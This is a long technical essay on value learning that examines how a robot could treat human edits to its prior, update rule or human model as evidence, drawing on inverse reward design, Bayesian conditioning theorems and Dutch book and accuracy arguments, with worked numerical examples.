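*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is the closest working precedent for this approach, because it treats one of the robot's own settings, its reward function, as evidence. A designer writes this function, called the proxy, with certain situations in mind and has probably forgotten something. The robot should therefore treat the proxy as an observation about the true reward and interpret it in light of the situations the designer was thinking about, rather than take it literally.

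The true weights w* score a path ξ by its features φ(ξ), as in the work on pushes. The designer picks proxy weights w̃ for a training environment M̃. The model assumes that

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

where E is the average over the paths the robot would take in M̃ if it pursued w̃. So a proxy is likely to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in training, as judged by the true reward. In the terms of Jeon and colleagues, the options are all the proxies the designer could have written, and each proxy's grounding is the robot's behaviour in the training environment.

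Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and tests it only on grass and dirt. The proxy reward gives no evidence about lava, because true rewards with and without a lava penalty would score the robot's training behaviour identically. The proxy is therefore equally probable under both, and the robot's prior about lava doesn't change. Say that prior gives lava a 20% chance of being harmful. The robot later has to choose between a short route, which loses 5 points if lava is harmless and 15 if it isn't, and a longer route that loses 8 either way. The short route loses 7 on average, so a robot that minimises its average loss drives through the lava. To avoid this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of plausible rewards and prefer the route with the best worst case, which here is the longer one.

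To apply the formula exactly, the robot would have to work out its behaviour under every proxy the designer might have written, which is usually impossible. The paper tries two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. In the other, the robot assumes that the designer gave β demonstrations of the behaviour the proxy produces, and then uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The more the robot trusts its designer, the more demonstrations it assumes.

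The experiments took place in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. The robot that treated the proxy as evidence entered lava less often than a robot that followed the proxy literally. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, with one reading it as the target and the other as grass. It went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

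In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava, only fifty raw measurements whose values depended on the terrain. It still avoided lava fairly well if the designer had defined the reward directly in terms of those measurements. If the designer had first trained a classifier to label the terrain as dirt, grass or target, every method did considerably worse, partly because the classifier could label lava as the target.

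These results are encouraging, but they come from very simple worlds with simulated designers. The model assumes that designers make independent random errors, while real designers are likely to repeat the same mistakes. The robot also needs a prior that gives some weight to the true reward, or something close to it. Its caution applies to good and bad surprises alike, so it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava.

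A written reward is a setting inside the machine, much like a prior, so the method extends naturally to edits. It also accounts for the situation the person had in mind, which the household calculation left out. An owner who resets the prior after a noisy evening gives the robot evidence about evenings, but perhaps almost none about mornings, when the owner is out.

The paper also openly accepts what looked like a flaw in the case of the three edits. It holds that the robot should treat rewards that lead to similar training behaviour as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote. That is sensible if the aim is to stop the robot trusting details the designer never tested. It is less helpful if the detail is the point of the edit, as it would be for an owner who raised the reliability because the robot was ignoring people.

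### Repeated revisions

Designers usually revise a reward after finding cases where the robot misbehaves. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate proxy for each environment and then combines the proxies. It assumes that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment. *Assisted Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) applies the idea to the whole cycle of revision. Each new version of the reward is further evidence about the true one, and the robot can look for environments in which the designer's next revision would be most informative.

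The test used a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. The reward had six features, including speed and distance from other vehicles. With simulated designers, the robot's estimate of the true reward did significantly better than the latest reward the designer had written. It also did better than estimates from environments chosen at random or for their difficulty. Some of the useful environments looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road.

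Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then wrote rewards for the same task. There was no true reward to score these against, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven criteria, such as collisions and leaving the road. The environments the robot chose led to the fewest violations on average. This part of the study compares ways of choosing environments, so the simulated designers provide better evidence for reading revisions at all.

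A value learner could use the same method to find out what an edit was for. The household robot could describe a case where the baby is sleeping and the record contains one quiet choice and one fast choice, then ask the owner how it should work. If the owner says "quietly", the answer fits resetting the prior better than it fits the other two edits. This would take only one question, but the robot would have to know which edits it was trying to tell apart.

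The assumption of independence is less plausible for revisions than for pushes or ordinary choices. He and Dragan treat each revised reward as independent of the previous ones, but designers usually start from the last version and change as little as they can. Owners probably edit learners the same way. If an owner raises the reliability to 0.95 and lowers it to 0.9 the next day, the second edit mostly corrects the first, so the two are not separate signals.

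### When the learner assumes the wrong options

All these methods need a list of what people could have done, and designers can get the list wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in a flashy wrapper because they never noticed the cheaper one beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

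The researchers simulated people giving demonstrations in four grid worlds and gave the robot various wrong lists. They measured regret against a robot that knew the right list, with 24 trials for each type of error. The median regret was zero for every type, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The averages differed widely:

| The robot's list compared with the person's | Is the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
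|---|---|---|
| Shorter, with nothing extra | Yes | 0.04 |
| Longer, with nothing missing | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some options missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Longer, with nothing missing | No | 0.228 |
| Some options missing and some extra | No | 2.059 |

A negative figure means the wrong list happened to help. The worst single case in the last row had a regret of 24.7. Such cases arise when the person picks the best of a few poor options, but the robot's list happens to contain only better ones. The robot then concludes that the person chose the worst option available and learns the opposite of what they want.

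The same thing can happen with an edit. Suppose the settings page lets the owner lower the household robot's prior on speed from 0.9 to 0.8 but no further. After the one quiet choice, a prior of 0.8 leaves the robot at exactly even odds, so let it work quietly on half of its jobs. The owner wants quiet and takes the best setting on offer. What the robot infers depends on the settings it thinks the owner could have picked:

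| Priors on speed that the robot thinks were available | The edit multiplies the odds of B by | Probability of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8, which is correct | 2 | 0.47 |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | ½ | 0.18 |

If the robot thinks the owner could have gone all the way to 0.5, the edit suggests that the owner is indifferent. If it also thinks the owner couldn't have kept the old setting, the edit suggests that the owner wants speed.

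Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of a long list. The table supports this, since the longest list makes the edit uninformative but doesn't reverse its meaning. But a long list is likely to contain many edits that amount to the same thing, which weakens the evidence from any one of them unless the formula corrects for similarity. The experiments also used only simulated demonstrations, mostly with randomly chosen lists, so they show how inference can fail but not how often it would.

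An owner who doesn't know that the robot has a settings page creates a more ordinary problem. By the logic of the off switch, leaving the learner alone is also a choice, with a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. One missed opportunity to edit would divide the odds of B by 4, which would lower its probability from 0.31 back to 0.10 and cancel the evidence from the quiet choice. A robot that reasoned like this every day would soon be almost certain that people wanted speed, even if nobody had ever opened the settings. The learner therefore needs to estimate whether people considered an edit before it can learn anything from the absence of one.

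### Keeping a record of the edit

A push registers in the arm's sensors, which are separate from the weights it changes, but an edit may leave no record. If the owner replaces the prior of 0.9 with 0.5 and restarts the robot, it is in the same state as a robot that left the factory with a prior of 0.5, so it has no observation to put into Bayes' rule. To treat the edit as evidence, the system must record the edit, the old and new settings, and the circumstances in a layer that the edit doesn't overwrite. The system must also still have the intervention model.

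A record of the edit alone may not be enough. In the assistance game, the robot can act optimally while storing only the state of the world and its current probabilities, because nobody changes the prior or the human model halfway through. If the household robot has stored only its probability of 0.31 for B, and not the quiet choice that led to it, raising the reliability in its human model from 0.8 to 0.95 has no effect until somebody makes another choice. If it has also stored the quiet choice, it can recalculate from the start and get 0.68, which is presumably what the owner intended.

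He and Dragan encounter a version of this problem when a designer adds a new feature to the reward. The robot's existing probabilities cover only the old features, so it has to recompute them with the new feature included, using every reward the designer has written so far. It can do this because it has kept those rewards and the environments they were written for.

A separate program, outside the part of the machine that people edit, could log each change and pass it to the learner as an observation. It would also note whether the learner has already used the change, so that the learner doesn't count it twice. This program would contain its own assumptions about what counts as an edit and who made it, and people might one day want to correct those too.

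## Which changes to a prior or an update rule can count as learning?

Suppose the household robot's log shows that the owner has reset its prior from 0.9 for speed (A) and 0.1 for quiet (B) to 0.5 for each. The robot could adopt the new numbers without treating the edit as evidence. To count the change as learning, it needs an observation that leads from the old numbers to the new ones by Bayes' rule. No observation could do this for some edits, while for others a suitable observation is possible but the robot's own models don't give the edit enough weight.

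### When an observation could have produced the new prior

Conditioning means updating by Bayes' rule on something one has learned for certain. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, worked out when conditioning could turn one distribution into another. The learner doesn't have to be able to describe the observation. It only has to exist in some larger space of possibilities, which divides the learner's hypotheses into finer cases. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, restates the theorem. Let P be the old distribution and P′ the new one. Conditioning on an event in a larger space can turn P into P′ if and only if there is a number K, at least 1, such that

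P′(h) ≤ K × P(h) for every hypothesis h.

To see why, suppose the event had probability q beforehand. Learning that it happened can multiply a hypothesis's probability by at most 1/q, so 1/q can serve as K. The probability rises by this full factor when the hypothesis makes the event certain. With finitely many hypotheses, a suitable K exists unless a hypothesis rises from zero, because no multiple of zero is positive.

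Resetting the robot's prior passes this test. The probability of B rises fivefold, so the event can have had a probability of at most one fifth. The odds of B against A go from 1:9 to 1:1, so the event must also be nine times as likely under B as under A. An edit would have a probability of exactly one fifth if every owner who wants quiet would make it, along with one in nine of those who want speed. A rarer edit with the same ratio also works, such as one that 45% of owners who want quiet and 5% of those who want speed would make.

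Under the robot's model of the human, the edit is weaker evidence than that. If the robot treats the edit as an ordinary choice of quiet, with 80% reliability, the odds of B rise only fourfold, which brings its probability to 0.31. (Grounding an early edit in the robot's next job, as in the previous section, multiplies the odds by only 1.7.) For the probability of B to reach 0.5, the robot would have to assume that people are right about edits 90% of the time.

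### Counting an edit twice

A robot that adopts the new prior and also treats the edit as evidence may use the same information twice. The table uses an assumed ratio of 4 for the edit.

| How the robot handles the edit | B after the edit | B after a quiet choice as well |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Keeps the old prior and treats the edit as evidence | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Adopts the new prior | 0.50 | 0.80 |
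| Does both | 0.80 | 0.94 |

An owner who sets even odds and then makes one quiet choice presumably expects the robot to end at 0.80. The robot that does both reaches 0.94, as if the owner had made two quiet choices. The owner would then need to make three fast choices, instead of two, to get it working fast again.

Both uses can be legitimate if they draw on different information. Perhaps the owner chose 0.5 because the manufacturer had no good data, and people who want quiet are also more likely to open the settings page. The robot could then adopt 0.5 and learn a little more from the fact that the owner opened the page. But it would need to know how much the owner's wishes had already influenced the choice of 0.5, which it can't tell from the number.

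### A suitable event is easy to find afterwards

The theorem guarantees that a suitable event exists in some larger space, but not that the robot had considered that event or given it the necessary probabilities beforehand. Anyone can construct the event after the change by working backwards from the new probabilities, even if someone changed the prior at random.

The theorem also covers a settings page that is wired backwards. Suppose a robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for B, and a switch should move it to 0.9 for owners who ask for quiet and to 0.1 for the rest, but does the reverse. Both shifts satisfy the theorem, even though both go the wrong way. Huttegger gives an example in which an agent will end up with one of two sets of beliefs, each of which gives a 90% probability to the agent having the other set. Something is clearly wrong with these beliefs, but the agent can still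 reach them by conditioning from a suitable prior. Huttegger concludes that the existence of a suitable event is at best a necessary condition for rational learning.

Huttegger also extends the theorem to cover every shift the learner might have made, which gives a stricter test. Suppose a learner will move to one of several new distributions. We can represent all these possible shifts as learning if and only if the old distribution is a weighted average of the new ones. This condition is a general form of the reflection principle.

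Suppose the robot expects a 10% chance that its owner will reset its prior to even odds tomorrow and a 90% chance that nothing will happen. If the reset counts as learning, B must fall from 0.10 to about 0.056 when no edit comes, because 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.056 ≈ 0.10. If the robot raises B after an edit but doesn't lower it when no edit comes, its update policy isn't Bayesian.

The online essay *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* prompted a debate about a similar requirement. One commenter argues that the best policy in an assistance game must satisfy "conservation of expected evidence about the reward", which rules out rigging the learning process. This guarantee holds inside the game, where the true reward is fixed and the model is correct. The commenter acknowledges that the policy may do badly in the real world if people's preferences change partway through.

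### Giving the robot a hypothesis about its own prior

To have assigned suitable probabilities beforehand, the robot needs a hypothesis about where its prior came from. Suppose the manufacturer based the 0.9 on a customer survey. If the survey was sound, 5% of owners want quiet, and if it was worthless, the robot should assume 50%. The robot gives the survey an eight in nine chance of being sound, which produces the original 0.10 for B.

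Now the owner resets the prior, and the robot considers this edit eight times as likely if the survey was worthless. The two possibilities become equally probable, and B rises to 0.275. If the edit were 72 times as likely, B would rise to 0.455. The edit alone can't raise B above 0.5, however strong the evidence, because showing that a survey was worthless doesn't show that people want quiet.

This fits an owner who thinks nobody had a good reason to favour speed. Treating the edit as a vote for quiet doesn't, since enough votes would push B towards certainty. But the robot can learn that its survey was worthless only because the designers anticipated that possibility.

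### Hypotheses that start at zero

The most useful edits may be the ones the theorem excludes. Suppose the owner wants the robot to work only when the house is empty, but the robot's hypotheses don't include this. The owner adds the hypothesis and gives it a probability of 0.2. Its probability was zero before, so no observation could have raised it, and the robot can't have learned it by Bayes' rule. Carey's shutdown examples and the robot arms with a missing feature have the same problem.

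Designers could reserve 1% of the prior for "something else". Raising that to 20% would then pass the test, with a K of 20. But "something else" doesn't predict how people will behave, so the robot can't calculate how much more likely an edit or a quiet choice would be if it were true. Someone would still have to specify those predictions, which is not conditioning.

A change to a prior over infinitely many hypotheses can fail the test even if no hypothesis has probability zero. Suppose a robot's hypotheses are ordered from simple to complicated, and each is half as probable as the one before. Its owner thinks this penalises complicated wishes too heavily and gives the nth hypothesis a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)) instead. The tenth hypothesis becomes about nine times as probable as before, and the twentieth about 2,500 times. The factor grows without limit, so no K is large enough.

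Setting a hypothesis's probability to zero, on the other hand, always passes the test on a finite list, because the robot might have seen something that the hypothesis makes impossible. But no later observation can raise that probability again, so if the owner sets B to zero on Monday and to 0.5 on Tuesday, the robot can't get from Monday's probabilities to Tuesday's by learning. Huttegger shows that both sets of probabilities could still come from conditioning the original prior on different events. The robot could therefore treat the second edit as replacing the first, but only if it has kept its original prior and not just its current probabilities.

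### Changing one probability among several

Real priors usually cover several connected questions. Suppose the robot also assigns a probability of 0.2 to a baby living in the house. The probability that people want quiet is 0.3 with a baby and 0.05 without one, which makes 0.10 overall. The owner then raises the overall probability to 0.5. How should the robot's probability that there is a baby change?

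The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for cases like this. His motive was that people often learn things they can't put into a sentence. As Huttegger describes it, someone looking at furniture in a dim room may come to think that it is probably brown, without seeing anything that settles the colour. Jeffrey conditioning accepts the new probability of the directly affected proposition and recalculates the rest:

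P′(X) = P(X | B) × P′(B) + P(X | not B) × P′(not B)

In the old distribution, the probability of a baby is 0.60 if people want quiet and about 0.16 if they don't. With B at 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.38. The owner's edit to a preference has almost doubled the probability the robot assigns to a baby.

Raising the probability of a baby is reasonable if the edit shows that this owner wants quiet, perhaps because of a baby. It is silly if the owner meant that the manufacturer had underestimated everyone's wish for quiet. In that case, the probability of a baby should stay at 0.2, while the probabilities of wanting quiet with and without a baby should both rise. Jeffrey's rule assumes that the probabilities conditional on B and on not-B don't change. Howson (1993), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, finds this assumption plausible but sees no conclusive argument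 for it.

We also learn little from the fact that an edit can be described as a Jeffrey shift. *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022) points out that on a finite or countable list of possibilities, none with zero probability, every shift is trivially a Jeffrey shift, because someone could supply each new probability separately. The description is informative only if at least two possibilities change by the same factor. In the example, "quiet with a baby" and "quiet without a baby" both become five times as probable under Jeffrey's rule. If the owner instead keeps the probability of a baby at 0.2 and sets the chance of wanting quiet to 0.8 with a baby and 0.425 without, all four combinations change by different factors, so the owner has to specify the whole distribution.

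### Treating the new prior as an expert's opinion

A person who hears someone else's probabilities faces a problem similar to the edited robot's, and statisticians have studied it. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) presents a fully Bayesian theory of how a decision maker can use an expert, and Dennis Lindley worked on the problem in the 1980s. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the many proposals. In the approach that *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* calls "supra Bayesian", the decision maker treats the expert's stated probabilities as data and asks how likely the expert would be to state them under each hypothesis.

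Morris (1977) derives a simple rule for a single expert who is calibrated, meaning that events the expert rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The decision maker multiplies the expert's probabilities by their own and rescales the results so they add up to one. Morris proves this for a continuous quantity, but the rule is easy to try with two hypotheses. If the robot starts at 0.9 and 0.1 and treats the owner's 0.5 and 0.5 as an expert opinion, it multiplies 0.9 by 0.5 and 0.1 by 0.5, rescales, and gets 0.9 and 0.1 again, so the edit has no effect.

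Multiplying the owner's stated probability by the robot's old prior makes sense if the owner is reporting separate information. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" then adds no information, so the robot keeps its old view. An expert would have to state 0.9 for B to move the robot from 0.9 for A to even odds. But an owner who has seen the old prior, thought about it and replaced it with 0.5 is giving a final judgment, and multiplying by the old prior would undo the change.

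| What the robot takes the owner's 0.5 to be | B after the edit |
|---|---|
| A separate opinion from a calibrated expert | 0.10 |
| One of two opinions to average with equal weight | 0.30 |
| A vote for quiet, with 80% reliability | 0.31 |
| A final verdict that already takes the old prior into account | 0.50 |

The averaging in the second row is a linear opinion pool, which *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* treats as the main alternative to the Bayesian approach. The pool is simpler because the robot doesn't need to model how experts arrive at their numbers, but someone still has to choose the weights.

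To choose between these interpretations, the robot has to know how well calibrated the editor is and how much of the editor's information it already has. It also matters whether the prior is about the editor's own preferences or other people's. An engineer setting a prior for thousands of homes is an expert estimating something uncertain. An owner usually knows whether they want quiet, so an owner who types 0.5 is probably saying something about the robot, not reporting a 50% chance of wanting quiet.

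### Why a Bayesian learner rates its own rule highest

A prior does nothing without assumptions about how to update it. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that these assumptions contain "almost the entirety of the problem". An owner may therefore want to edit the update rule, for example by making the robot count every choice twice. But there are several well-known arguments that a Bayesian learner should reject any rule but its own.

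The oldest of them concerns betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. Howson presents a short version of an argument that Paul Teller published in 1973 and credited to David Lewis. Applied to the household robot, it runs as follows. The robot starts with its original prior and plans to count the next choice twice. Its current probabilities put B at 0.31 after a quiet choice, but under the planned rule it will move to 0.64. A bookmaker who knows the rule offers three bets:

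1. The robot sells, for 30.77 dollars, a bet that pays 100 dollars if people want quiet. Both sides cancel this bet if the next choice is fast.
2. The robot pays 8.64 dollars for a bet that returns 33.23 dollars if the next choice is quiet. It considers this fair because it gives a quiet choice a probability of 0.26.
3. If the choice is quiet, the robot buys the first bet back for 64 dollars, which is now its fair price.

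If the choice is fast, the robot loses the 8.64 dollars it paid for the second bet. If the choice is quiet, it loses 33.23 dollars by selling at 30.77 and buying back at 64. The second bet covers this loss but still costs 8.64 dollars, so the robot's net loss is the same in both cases.

The argument applies only if the learner has fixed its rule in advance. Howson notes, following Ian Hacking, that no such set of bets works against someone who simply picks new probabilities after seeing the evidence, as long as the new ones are coherent. He also agrees with David Christensen that changing one's mind isn't inconsistent. Someone who considers one price fair today and another fair tomorrow doesn't accept both at once. So an owner who changes the prior without warning doesn't expose the robot to a guaranteed loss, although a bookmaker could guarantee one by learning the rule of a robot that keeps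 counting every choice twice.

Howson also describes someone who is certain of a claim but fears that a brain lesion will make them doubt it tomorrow. They shouldn't give up the claim today just because they expect to doubt it later. A robot that expects a vandal to reset its prior is in the same position, so it can't simply adopt now whatever probabilities it expects to have after an edit.

### What the accuracy argument assumes

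Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, replace the bets with a measure of accuracy and prove that, under certain conditions, conditioning is the only update rule that maximises expected accuracy. One simple measure is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the robot's probability for B and the truth, which is 1 if people want quiet and 0 if they don't. The table gives the average penalty after one choice, calculated first with the robot's own prior and then with the prior of an owner who starts from even odds. In every row, the robot starts with B at 0.10.

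| What the robot does with the choice | Average penalty by the robot's prior | Average penalty by an even prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.090 | 0.410 |
| Counts it once, as in Bayes' rule | 0.075 | 0.296 |
| Counts it twice | 0.104 | 0.191 |

Counting the choice twice is even worse than ignoring it when judged by the robot's own prior, but it is the best of the three options when judged by the even prior, because it partly makes up for a bad starting prior. Resetting the prior and then counting the choice once would do better still, with a penalty of 0.160.

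The theorem is still true in both columns, because it compares rules only by the prior the learner started from. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* states that conditioning does best "by the lights of the agent's original credence function". An owner who distrusts that original function can accept the proof and still want the edit. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out a parallel argument by Brown, with the same limitation, that an agent choosing an update rule in advance expects to act at least as well with conditioning as with any other rule.

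Both kinds of argument also depend on what the learner might observe. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, points out that the betting theorems require the possible pieces of evidence to be mutually exclusive, and argues that this assumption can't be relaxed. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, shows that Greaves and Wallace's result holds only if the evidence meets the same condition and the learner is certain that whatever it learns is true. Without these conditions, the learner maximizes expected accuracy by conditioning on the fact that it has learned a proposition, rather than on the proposition itself.

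A log of edits can easily break both conditions. One possible entry might record that someone reset the prior and another that the owner did, and these don't exclude each other. Entries can also be false. Suppose that in a given month 9% of owners who want quiet reset the prior, against 1% of those who want speed, and that a software fault creates a false entry in another 2% of homes of either kind. A robot that treats the entry as true multiplies the odds of B by 9 and reaches a probability of 0.50. A robot that follows Schoenfield's advice uses how often the entry appears, which is in 11% of homes where the owner wants quiet and 3% of the others, and reaches only 0.29.

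### Which rule edits amount to a new likelihood?

Some edits to the update rule are claims about the world. If there are two hypotheses and each choice multiplies the odds between them by 4, an edit that counts each choice twice multiplies the odds by 16 instead. Bayes' rule would do the same without the edit if people were right 94% of the time, since 0.94 is about 16 times 0.06. The edit is therefore equivalent to a new likelihood, which is the set of probabilities for each choice under each hypothesis. The robot can interpret it as a claim that people are more reliable than it had assumed.

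This stops working if the robot has a third hypothesis, C, that people don't care and pick at random. Suppose A, B and C each start at one third. After one quiet choice, ordinary conditioning gives B 0.53, C 0.33 and A 0.13. Counting the choice twice gives B 0.69, C 0.27 and A 0.04. A fast choice swaps the probabilities of A and B and leaves C's the same. So whichever choice people make, the double-counting robot becomes less convinced that they don't care.

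No set of likelihoods could produce this pattern. By Huttegger's extension, the old probability of C would have to be an average of the possible new ones, and 0.33 can't be an average of 0.27 and 0.27. The same test works for other edits to the rule. One lists everything the robot might observe, works out its new probabilities in each case, and checks whether the old ones are a weighted average of them.

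The principle of maximum entropy fails this test. When a learner finds out an average instead of an event, the rule chooses the new distribution that satisfies the average and otherwise assumes as little as possible. Suppose a learner assigns equal probabilities to a die's six faces and will find out that its average roll is either 2.5 or 4.5. The rule gives a three a probability of 0.165 in the first case and 0.114 in the second, both below the original one sixth (about 0.167). *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (2025) discusses a theorem by Friedman and Shimony that shows how general the problem is. For a die like this, the rule agrees with conditioning in a larger space only if the learner finds out that the average is 3.5, which it already expected. Any single shift on the die would pass Diaconis and Zabell's test, but the rule as a whole can't be conditioning.

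Other edits have a sensible Bayesian interpretation even though they look like arbitrary changes to the rule. Suppose the owner makes the robot move its probabilities halfway back to the prior every month. Under the original rule, this discards evidence. But it is exactly right if the owner's wishes have a 50% chance each month of being redrawn from the prior. The edit is then evidence about how quickly the owner's preferences change.

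Research on learning from pushes has similar cases. Losey and colleagues' one-feature rule is based on a claim about how people correct robots, and raising the learning rate α amounts to widening the prior. A robot that was told only which line of code had changed could easily misinterpret an edit to either the rule or α.

Some edits carry no information about people. For example, an engineer may replace a crude approximation with a better one. The robot's conclusions then change only because it works out more accurately what its existing assumptions imply. It would be a mistake for the robot to also treat this bug fix as evidence that its owner prefers quiet.

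When an edit doesn't amount to a new likelihood, the robot can still learn from the owner's decision to make it. An owner who chooses the double-counting rule probably dislikes what the robot has been doing, even if the rule makes no sense as a description of people. But the robot has to decide which rule to apply to the edit. Starting from the original prior, with only A and B as hypotheses, the old rule counts the edit once and raises the probability of B to 0.31, so the robot keeps working fast. The new rule counts it twice and raises the probability to 0.64, so the robot switches to working quietly. Bayes' rule can't settle this, because the choice is between Bayes' rule and a replacement for it, so the designers have to decide in advance which rule applies to an edit of the rule.

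## What happens when the edit changes the model of the human?

A value learner uses its human model to interpret what people do, including the edits they make to the learner. When engineers edit the human model itself, the learner needs a human model to interpret that edit, and it has at least two to choose from, the old one and the edited one.

Suppose the household robot assumes that people pick what they want only 60% of the time. Its prior for B, that people want quiet, is 0.1, and someone has made one quiet choice. That choice multiplies the odds of B by 1.5 (0.6 against 0.4) and raises its probability to 0.14, so the robot still works fast. Engineers then raise the assumed reliability to 95%. One quiet choice now multiplies the odds by 19, which is enough to make the robot work quietly. As before, the robot can treat the edit as a choice of quiet work, but it has to decide whether to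 count that choice as 60% or 95% reliable.

| How the robot treats the two events | The choice multiplies the odds of B by | The edit multiplies them by | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model for both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| New model for the choice, edit not treated as evidence | 19 | 1 | 0.68 |
| New model for the choice, old model for the edit | 19 | 1.5 | 0.76 |
| New model for the choice, separate 80% figure for the edit | 19 | 4 | 0.89 |
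| New model for both | 19 | 19 | 0.98 |

With the old model the robot keeps working fast, and with the new one it is almost certain that people want quiet. If the robot uses the old model, it judges the engineers by the figure they are trying to correct. The new model has the opposite fault. The higher the figure the engineers type, the more weight the robot gives their edit, so a careless, overconfident edit would sway it most. If they had typed 99%, B would have reached 0.999.

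Using a separate figure for edits removes this circularity, but the designers have to choose that figure in advance. A later section covers whether it must then stay fixed.

### Inferring reliability along with preferences

The robot could also treat reliability as something to infer, as Bobu and colleagues' robot arm does with β. Suppose it gives even odds to people being 60% or 95% reliable, and applies whichever figure is true to both choices and edits. It then tracks four combinations:

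| Combination | At the start | After the quiet choice | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People want quiet and are 95% reliable | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| People want quiet and are 60% reliable | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| People want speed and are 95% reliable | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| People want speed and are 60% reliable | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

B ends at 0.46, so the robot narrowly chooses to keep working fast. The probability that people are 95% reliable starts at 0.50, falls to 0.25 after the quiet choice and recovers only to 0.34 after the edit. The robot ends up less confident that people are reliable than it was at the start, even though the engineers have told it that they are. This happens because the robot was nearly sure people wanted speed, so a quiet choice looked like a mistake.

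This calculation treats the edit as more evidence for quiet and ignores what the engineers typed. They may know nothing about this household but have good data on how often people press the wrong button. In that case, the edit is evidence about reliability and not directly about quiet. If engineers are four times as likely to make this edit when people are 95% reliable, B ends at 0.45. For B to pass one half, they would have to be more than six times as likely. If the robot believes them completely, B reaches 0.68, the same figure as in the row of the first table where the robot applies the edit without treating it as evidence. Applying an edit without question therefore amounts to treating it as a perfectly trustworthy report about people that carries no other information.

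*How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that a learner always needs a joint prior of this kind over human rewards and human policies. The example supports this, but even with a joint prior, the designers still have to decide whether an edit is a vote, a report or some of both.

### An edit that tells the learner to trust edits less

Engineers might also edit the robot to trust people's edits less, perhaps because owners keep changing settings they don't understand. This seems paradoxical, because if the robot trusts the edit, it should stop trusting edits, including this one, and then it has no reason to have accepted it.

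The paradox of an edit that declares edits untrustworthy disappears if the robot is already uncertain whether to trust edits. Suppose it assigns probability 0.9 to edits being right 95% of the time and 0.1 to their being random. A reliable editor would declare edits untrustworthy only by mistake, with probability 0.05, while a random editor would do so half the time. The edit therefore multiplies the odds that edits are random by 10, which raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.53. The robot can learn from this edit even though it casts doubt on edits, because a reliable editor would rarely make it.

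The opposite edit, which declares edits trustworthy, is much weaker evidence. It has a probability of 0.95 from a trustworthy editor and 0.5 from a random one, so it multiplies the odds of trustworthiness by only 1.9. Distrust is therefore easier to create than to reverse. If the engineers regret the first edit, they have to make the opposite edit four times to get the robot back to at least its original level of trust. If they had fixed the reliability of edits at 50%, they could still change the number by hand, but the robot would learn nothing from that or any other later edit.

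The calculation also leaves out the possibility that an intruder made the edit. Someone who wants to stop the owners from correcting the robot has good reason to make this edit. If the robot had a hypothesis that covered this case, and its log showed who made the edit, it would become suspicious of that person rather than of edits in general.

### Why watching more behaviour may not help

In the four-way example, enough ordinary choices would settle both questions. If the owner picks quiet 95 times out of 100, the robot can be nearly sure that the owner wants quiet and is 95% reliable. But this works only because both reliability figures are above one half. Suppose instead that the robot considers reliabilities of 95% and 5% equally likely. Someone who wants quiet and is 95% reliable picks quiet just as often as someone who wants speed and is 5% reliable, so B stays at 0.1 whatever anyone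 chooses.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. It models a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and error, so it serves as the human model. Even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces exactly that behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward and always output what the person does.

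Suppose an owner picks quiet every evening and fast every morning. All these explanations fit perfectly:

| What the owner wants | How the owner acts on it |
|---|---|
| Quiet in the evening and speed in the morning | Always does what they want |
| Speed in the evening and quiet in the morning | Always does the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Presses these buttons regardless |
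| Quiet all day | Gets impatient in the morning, picks speed and regrets it |

Preferring simple explanations, the usual way to choose among many, doesn't settle what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and reward. Any pair that fits contains a description of the behaviour, since applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The first three explanations consist of that description plus a line or two of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so any sensible explanation has an about equally simple counterpart in which the person wants the reverse.

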